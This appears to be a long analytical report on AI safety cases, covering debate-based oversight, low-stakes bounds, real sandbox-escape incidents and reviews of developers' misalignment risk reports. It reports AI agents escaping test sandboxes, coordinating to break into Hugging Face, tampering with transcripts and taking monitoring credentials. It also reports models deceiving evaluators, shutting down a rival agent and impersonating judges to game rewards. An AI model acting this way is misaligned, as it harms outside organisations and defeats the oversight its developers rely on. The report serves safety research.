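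Prover-estimator debate changes the honest side's task. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then bets that the estimate for one sub-claim is too high or too low. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. The sub-claim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point and the prover gains very little.

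The method works only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability factor s if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × e whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most e. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so s is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake is enough, and s is 50. In a proof with 1,000 essential steps, s is 1,000.

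A correct but unstable argument loses the debate. This makes the method less useful, but it does not make a false answer more likely to win.

The theorem behind this method was still unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch. Three of the present authors found and fixed an error in the published version's definition of stability. A proof therefore has to be checked, like any other evidence in a safety case.

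The corrected theorem has demanding conditions. For a debate with d levels, it guarantees that fewer than 5δ of the answers are wrong if two quantities are each below

δ / s^(d+1).

Two quantities have to be measured. The first is how far the debaters are from their best play, and the second is the share of questions for which the prover lacks a stable argument or cannot answer every sub-claim. With δ = 1%, s = 4 and five levels, the limit on this share is 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 in a million, and the guarantee is an error rate below 5%. By the zero-failure rule, confirming that the share is this small would take about 1.2 million questions with no exceptions. Training might work well without meeting these conditions, but the theorem would not show that it had.

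Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger result in October, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their version, the opponent wins if it shows that an argument is too unstable. Otherwise, it picks a sub-claim at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. If the original claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1/s chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level. With s = 4 and five levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the error, so about 3,100 debates would expose it with 95% probability. If each claim split into 99 sub-claims, checking every one would take 9.5 billion judgements.

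This guarantee holds for every stable question, while the earlier one holds only on average. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it uses human judgement only as a source of answers. For stable questions, the assumption about obfuscated arguments now has solid theoretical support. Neither paper measures how many real research questions are stable.

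### Good human input

Both proofs assume that the human judgements at the end of a debate are correct. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Training would also need more judgements than people could make, so an AI model would simulate the human judge. The developer therefore has to measure how often people are wrong and how well the simulation matches them. Trial debates can test both on questions whose right answers are known. For other questions, there is no established way to find biases that the testers share.

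In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer, did not help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

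The improvement for people is encouraging because about half of them started with a false belief about the topic, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time after the debate. The debates were short and did not divide claims into sub-claims, so they do not show how accurate people would be on the much narrower questions at the end of a recursive debate.

Small error rates in the judge may lead to much larger ones in the model. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems that a model can learn with d mistakes if the judge is perfect. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, every model makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. With d = 10, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the model wrong roughly 10% of the time, ignoring constant factors. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the model's error rate can eventually fall to about the judge's. These are worst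 cases, and the judge's errors may have less effect on real research questions.

The time needed for human judging looks like less of an obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits of a debate a judge has to inspect, called Debate Query Complexity, can be very small even for complex problems. A developer could then put more resources into each judgement, for example by asking several experts.

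### Debate in real training runs

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic to oppose it, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when training included a critic.

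| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues also had debaters play against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. After about 40% of the training, neither side was consistently improving. This is useful evidence that training had settled, but it cannot rule out better strategies.

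The experiment also suggests how large ε′ could be. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and even with debate a quarter of the answers were wrong. Many of those mistakes were probably on problems the model could not solve, but a wrong research result can mislead a company whatever its cause.

Debate also created a new way to fool the judge. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

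In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training the models. Debate made the judge more accurate in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. A developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

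These experiments used problems whose answers a computer can check, but the sketch is about research questions, which often have no such answers. There is also little practical experience with such oversight methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### When mistakes are cheap enough

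Once the system is in use, the questions it is asked may differ from those in training. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by continuing the debates and retraining the model on the results. The model will still make mistakes before retraining corrects them, so the argument works only if the company can tolerate those mistakes.

Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, states this condition precisely. Let ρ be the most that any single decision could cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The aim is then to keep the system's regret, the value lost compared with a fully aligned system, to the order of

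ρk√T.

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. This bound assumes that the training signal is perfect. If a fraction ε′ of answers is still wrong at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so more training of the same kind does not remove it.

For example, let the worst decision waste $10 of computing time, let retraining take effect after 100 decisions, and let ε′ be 1%. Taking the unknown constant in the bound as 1 gives these figures:

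| Decisions | Loss if every decision were the worst possible | Loss while learning (ρk√T) | Loss from remaining errors (ρε′T) | Total as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | 101% |
| 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 | 11% |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 2% |

The bound is useless for the first 10,000 decisions and becomes informative only after long use. If ε′ were 25%, as in the mathematics experiment, the remaining errors alone could cause a quarter of the worst-case loss, however long the system ran.

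The proof has another gap. Christiano notes that the standard result covers convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks if an aligned model is easy enough to find, but his argument is informal.

### One irreversible action

Now suppose that one of the million decisions gives the agent a chance to copy itself out of the data centre, and that escaping would cost $1 billion. Since ρ is the largest possible loss from any one decision, it rises from $10 to $1 billion. The first term of the bound rises from $1 million to $100 trillion, which guarantees nothing. Retraining after every decision would reduce that term only to $1 trillion. With an error rate of 1%, the agent makes about 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and a single escape among them would cause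 the $1 billion loss.

Retraining can change what the model does next, but it cannot bring back a copy that has left the data centre. The low-stakes condition therefore depends on the data centre being sealed, and environments that were thought to be sealed have failed before.

Sabotage is less sudden. Buhl and colleagues argue that it would take several bad actions in the same run. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and successful sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 1 in 5 million. But a scheming agent could take no bad actions in two runs out of three and 30 in the third. The average would still be 1%, but a third of the runs would be sabotaged.

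The company therefore needs evidence that errors do not cluster, as well as a limit on the average error rate. Before using a paper, it would have a separately trained checker debate the paper several times, which should stop some sabotage. Repeating the check helps much less if the checker misses the same kind of problem every time.

Resets are meant to stop the agent from spreading a plan over several runs. They fail if the agent can leave information for a later run, for example in a paper that developers include with their next question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that honest debaters can still disclose unwanted information in what they write, so rewarding correct answers would not necessarily prevent such leaks.

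### Auditing the answers

The company could check the error rate directly by having people redo a random sample of the agent's work. The zero-failure rule requires about 300 answers without a mistake to support a 1% limit. Buhl and colleagues expect each task to take a person 5 to 15 days, so the audit would take one person roughly 6 to 18 years.

The model would also keep changing during the audit. RobotCorp could withhold merge rights until it had retested a changed agent, but for the research agent, frequent retraining is itself the safety measure. The 300 answers would come from many versions, so finding no errors in them would not establish the latest version's error rate. But if 10% of answers were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one mistake about 96% of the time.

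## Test environments that were believed to be sealed

The safety case for the research agent assumes that it cannot reach the outside world. Tests of dangerous abilities depend on the same assumption. To measure the most a model can do, developers switch off the safeguards that protect customers and the public, and rely on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to contain the model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that models had reached the internet from environments the companies had believed were sealed.

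### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other, but they got past both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

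The independent evaluation group METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read much of the material. They did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so the public account of who noticed it and when comes from OpenAI.

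According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents' first confirmed internet access through the shared service they later used in the attack was on 26 May, during training. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

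On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, responders found that the agents had also taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again. The managers responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

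Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July and concerned something else they were doing inside OpenAI's own network. This was 54 days after the first confirmed internet access and eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face.

These agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. The company found in later experiments that its normal product software and instructions could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence about the test environment than about the products customers use.

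### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models did not have to escape from anything, because they already had internet access. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without it, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open without either company knowing.

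The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic realised that its search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It covered far more material than the first search, but its result still deserves some caution because the first search had missed one of the four.

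Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had relied on the models' statements that they thought their targets were simulated, and later concluded that it had given those statements too much weight. Claude Mythos 5 had dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is therefore poor evidence that they are, and the same reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's newer monitors.

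### The training run of 20 September

By September OpenAI had a safety case for training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company on the two assumptions behind it: the model had no way of reaching the live internet, and monitoring would catch it if it ever got through.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to question a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered a test question, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from its task, and four asked how to get fuller access to the web.

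The monitoring worked, but the run did not stop automatically. OpenAI had expected it to, though staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

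| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, four incidents | OpenAI, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company assumed | Agents could reach neither the internet nor each other | The tests had no internet access | The run had no live internet access, and monitoring would catch a breach |
| What was true | Agents had done both by late May | The connection was open | A gap allowed limited access; monitoring caught it |
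| How the company found out | An alert about other activity | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert about the run |
| Delay | 54 days from first confirmed internet access | About three months for the earliest of the first three; about seven for the fourth | About 2.5 hours from acknowledging the alert to stopping the run |

### What would have exposed the failures

Anthropic's assumption was false from the start, and a simple check would have shown it. Before each run, a program inside the test environment could have tried to contact an outside address. Any reply would have been a reason not to start the run.

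Anthropic relied on a much weaker check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. Across the four incidents, seven runs went wrong. If reviewers read a random fraction f of all transcripts and recognise every break-in they read, the chance that they find at least one of the seven is

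1 − (1 − f)⁷.

A 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of finding one, and a 10% sample about a 52% chance. Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to work, since each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the sandbox before every evaluation and to end any run that leaves its permitted scope.

The environment that failed on 20 September would probably have passed the same connection test, because OpenAI's restrictions did block the agent's direct request. Finding the gap required continuing to look for other routes after the direct request failed, as the agent did.

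OpenAI's isolation in July can be described as an assumption that had stopped being true. The flaws were in the software before any agent found them, so a route out had always existed, but OpenAI's agents may have been unable to find one until May. OpenAI's records include a failed attempt on 8 May and the first confirmed success on 26 May. The agents had become more persistent and had begun to share what they learned. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed infrastructure outside their task more often as training went on.

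That rate would have been a useful warning if someone had tracked it at the time. So would a record of every outside connection, checked against a list of approved destinations. OpenAI could also have counted broken tasks, since agents with no legitimate way to succeed had the most reason to look for another way. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

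Staff had already seen unauthorised internet access in May and an alert in June, but they had no threshold that obliged them to act, so more data would not have been enough. If the safety case for the tests had included the condition "no unapproved outside connections, and all runs stop at the first one", the observation in May would have required a halt about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

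OpenAI did not adequately test the assumption that agents could not communicate. Its monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on internal coding and major training runs, and did not cover every test that used tools. According to METR, the shared service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI could have checked for separation by leaving a harmless marker in one agent's environment and seeing whether an agent in another environment could read it. A daily count of files that one agent wrote and another opened would have revealed the message board while it was still small.

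An automatic stop also has to be measured. OpenAI could regularly trigger a test alert during a real run and record how long the run takes to end. Otherwise it may not find out that the stop doesn't work until an incident, as happened in September.

One shared service undermined both kinds of isolation in July, so a safety case that counted them as two independent protections would have been wrong. Agents can also interfere with telemetry. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to keep records where agents cannot alter them. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

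### What OpenAI measures and what it promises

OpenAI announced many changes between August and November. Only some of them produce evidence that a safety case could use.

| Change | What kind of support it gives |
|---|---|
| Frontier training takes place without live internet access | An assumption, and one that failed on 20 September |
| OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break containment | A measurement |
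| Monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes | A target that OpenAI can check against its logs |
| Staff pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false | A rule that OpenAI can check against its logs |
| A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time | A promise until OpenAI has tested it |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and halted more work in September | Completed actions, which show that the company will sometimes stop |
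| Every frontier training run has a full safety case | An aspiration |

The 30-minute target comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags concerning activity, so the target doesn't limit how long activity can continue before the system detects it, and it doesn't cover activity the system misses. OpenAI would need to measure detection separately, for example by planting violations and recording what share the monitor finds and how long it takes to find them.

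The rule about pausing has had at least one discouraging test, on 20 September, when the run continued for about five times the 30 minutes that staff are supposed to have. This may not have broken the rule, which applies only to likely violations of a critical security boundary, because it is unclear whether the alert had that priority. A reviewer had acknowledged the alert, so the proposed automatic pause would not have helped either if it was triggered only when nobody answered.

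OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity in July and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result is useful, but the company improved its detection methods after studying that attack. A better test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's builders had not seen. The monitoring also needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

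The containment tests are the most valuable of the changes because they can prove the safety case wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. The models have at least partly succeeded. The findings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. OpenAI uses several layers of containment, so a model that gets through one may still be contained by the others.

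If the tests stop finding escapes, the result will still be hard to interpret. Suppose 3,000 independent attempts produce no escape. By the zero-failure rule, the escape rate is then at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 20,000 would produce 20 escapes on average. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million, OpenAI would need 3 million attempts without an escape. Even at that rate, a batch of 20,000 would have a 2% chance of at least one escape. One may be enough, since the agents in July passed on what they had found. OpenAI would also have to repeat the tests for each more capable model.

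Better sandboxes alone are unlikely to solve the containment problem. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect security controls to be insufficient by themselves as agents improve. OpenAI now says it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power,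 because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines would give several senior managers a veto over each run, and the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store agents' transcripts where nobody can change them, and use versions of the model still in training to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach. The guidelines do not cover internal use of a model or its release to customers.

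### Should development depend on safety cases?

Some people in the industry want to go further and let a company proceed only if outside auditors accept its safety case. Westover (2026) argues against this in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a research group. He objects mainly that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

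He also thinks that such a system would act too late. Thieves could steal a poorly secured company's methods before it deployed anything, and there might be too little time to negotiate with other countries. Companies might also avoid tests in which their models could misbehave, since a bad result could stop their work. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic lend some support to this last point, because most of them became known through the companies' own records of such tests.

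Westover supports risk assessment as one input to decisions, but he wants limits that do not depend on winning an argument about each model. His suggestions include barring companies from using any model for AI research until six months after they make it, and restricting the computing power they use for that research. He would also pursue an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

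The September incident partly supports his view. OpenAI's safety case contained a false assumption, and the training run went ahead. No one could have learned from the safety case that the assumption was false, because the case only stated the assumption.

The reply is that a written assumption can at least be checked and enforced. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, where it argues that international standards could define what counts as high-quality evidence and how rigorous safeguards have to be. On 30 November it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). It wants the whole industry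 to share the standards so that a company that stops does not lose ground to its rivals.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules it could help write, but others also see value in the approach. Buhl and colleagues argue in a 2024 paper on frontier AI that safety cases can help with both self-regulation by companies and regulation by governments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, is unsure that OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks a full and genuine version would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

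OpenAI's own record gives the reply some support. In May and June, staff saw signs that agents were not isolated, and the tests continued. In September, a similar sign contradicted a written premise of the safety case. The company stopped the run on the day the problem was caught or soon after, then halted its most advanced training. The written premise was probably not the only reason for the different response, because after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI also had better monitoring and far more cause to be careful. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the safety case contributed.

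Westover's objection and the reply also concern different decisions. An unauthorised connection shows that a containment assumption is false, and a regulator could require a company to stop when it finds one, without anyone having to prove that a dangerous model is safe. Permission to continue is harder to justify, because even after months without a detected connection, the monitor may have missed one or the next model may find a new route. A regulator could therefore enforce the conditions in a safety case without treating the case as sufficient grounds for approval.

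Such checks would still be necessary under Westover's proposals. During a six-month delay, companies would presumably keep training new models and testing their most dangerous abilities, and they would need to know whether the test environments were connected to the internet.

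## Anthropic's low-risk claim and METR's review

No single discovery could prove that a model has no harmful goals, so a developer who claims this has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence. Anthropic did so in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, and concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of 15 July. METR reviewed the argument in October and agreed with the conclusion, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm.

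### How Anthropic argues for "low"

Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in February. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, Anthropic raised the rating because of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in tests meant to bring out dangerous tendencies. The model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to bypass the limits of its test environment. When several agents had to compete in one workspace, it shut down a rival. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) had already reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others when told to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. Anthropic thinks the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating.

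In its argument, Anthropic treats different kinds of misalignment separately. Known misalignment is bad behaviour it has already seen. Unknown misalignment could be context-dependent, appearing only in certain circumstances, or pervasive, affecting most of what the model does.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
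| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low | No separate claim |

Limited capability supports all four rows. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. This claim resembles the one about stealth in Google's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and has the same weakness, which is that how much stealth a model needs depends on who is watching.

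The evidence about alignment matters most for pervasive misalignment. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained the present models, and "unlikely" based on its alignment tests. It combines these judgments into "very unlikely". That is reasonable if each kind of evidence had a separate chance of revealing the problem. But Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models by similar tests. If those tests cannot detect a hidden goal, the earlier models and the present ones could both have it and look equally safe.

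The remaining support for the low-risk claim is monitoring and other safeguards. Some of Anthropic's software reviews Claude's actions inside the company afterwards. Other measures can block an action before it happens, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Reviewing actions afterwards protects only against damage that the company can still undo, so Anthropic's claim that safeguards would probably prevent irreversible catastrophes has to rest mostly on the blocking measures.

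Anthropic itself lists several defeaters. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but this review is weak support because Claude could share the fault it was looking for.

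Anthropic's "low" rating has no number attached, and it applies to a particular date, not to a period ahead. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, makes a broader criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), writing that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

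### What METR found

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

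They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is the most serious criticism, because it affects how much anyone can learn from the rating. Suppose Anthropic's process would produce a rating of "low" or better 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 80% of the time if it were much higher. By Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, the rating has a weight of (0.95 − 0.80)/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09. The rise from "very low" to "low" shows that some unfavourable evidence can change the rating, but the process has never been tested on a high risk.

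METR's two earlier reviews of Anthropic's misalignment claims were milder.

| Review | Main models | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Some doubts about reasoning and evidence |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Evidence mostly clear, but some parts needed deeper analysis |
| October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate |

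*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that sabotage risk was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic wrote the report as practice for obligations it expected to have later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also applied its assessment to future models within a stated scope. METR's March review covered two versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. METR was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could have weakened the alignment tests, and that some misaligned behaviour could have gone unnoticed.

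The tone may have changed for reasons other than weaker arguments from Anthropic. For the earlier reviews, METR saw material beyond the published reports, and in March it also used its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. The October 2026 reviewers could not check whether Anthropic had better evidence that it left out of its report. The models had also become more capable, so an argument that was good enough for Opus 4 might not be enough for Mythos 5.

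### When the main support is temporary

A correct conclusion with a weak argument is a reasonable basis for using the model in question. It becomes a problem when the developer builds the next one. For misalignment to cause a catastrophe, the model has to be misaligned, it has to be capable enough, and it has to get past the safeguards. Suppose the chance of severe misalignment is 10%, the chance that such a model is capable enough is 1%, and the chance that the safeguards then fail is 50%. (These figures are illustrative.) The risk is

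10% × 1% × 50% = 0.05%.

If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times higher. To bring it back to 0.05%, Anthropic would have to reduce the product of the other two numbers from 5% to 0.1%. METR criticizes the evidence for those two numbers as poor. If Anthropic found that its models had strong covert capabilities, it would have little to replace the argument that they lacked them.

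In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its evidence of limited capability gave strong reassurance against harm that requires long, reliable and undetected work, but less against harm from a single action. For example, a model that cannot keep up a deception for weeks may still be able to delete something important.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its study used employee interviews and about 11 weeks of internal company data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

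METR reached a similarly mixed verdict about a different danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is meant to flag a danger before it becomes acute.

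A conditional safety case could make explicit how the low-risk claim depends on capability. The company would state that the risk is low as long as its models fail a named set of tests of covert ability, and would specify in advance the score at which the claim would no longer hold. A new model that reached that score would need a new argument, whatever rating the previous model had.

### What a quiet monitor is worth

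Monitoring is the obvious replacement for limited capability, since it can keep working after a model becomes dangerous. It also produces telemetry that other conditions in a safety case rely on. But a lack of alerts is evidence of safety only if the monitor would probably have reported an incident. That depends on its sensitivity, the share of real incidents it reports, as it did for the sepsis alarm.

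Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its agents did something seriously wrong last month. Its monitor then reports nothing. If the monitor catches a share s of incidents, Bayes' rule gives

P(incident | no report) = 0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9].

| Share of incidents the monitor catches | Chance of an incident before reading the log | Chance after a quiet month | Weight of the evidence |
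|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 10% | 8.2% | 0.11 |

The last column uses Bloomfield and Rushby's formula. Both companies have the same empty log, but one has good evidence that nothing happened and the other has learned almost nothing. (False alarms do not change these results if they are equally common with and without an incident.)

A weak monitor is more likely to catch at least one incident if there are many and its chances of catching each are independent. If it misses a single incident 80% of the time, it would miss all of five only 33% of the time. But an agent that has found a way past the monitor can use the same method five times, and the chance that the monitor misses all five incidents is then still 80%.

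A company cannot tell from the log how good its monitor is. Suppose it thinks the monitor is equally likely to be one that catches 90% of incidents or one that catches 20%. If the monitor flags nothing for a month, the chance that an incident occurred is 4.8%. The chance that the monitor is the good one falls slightly, from 50% to 48%, because a poor monitor is more likely to flag nothing.

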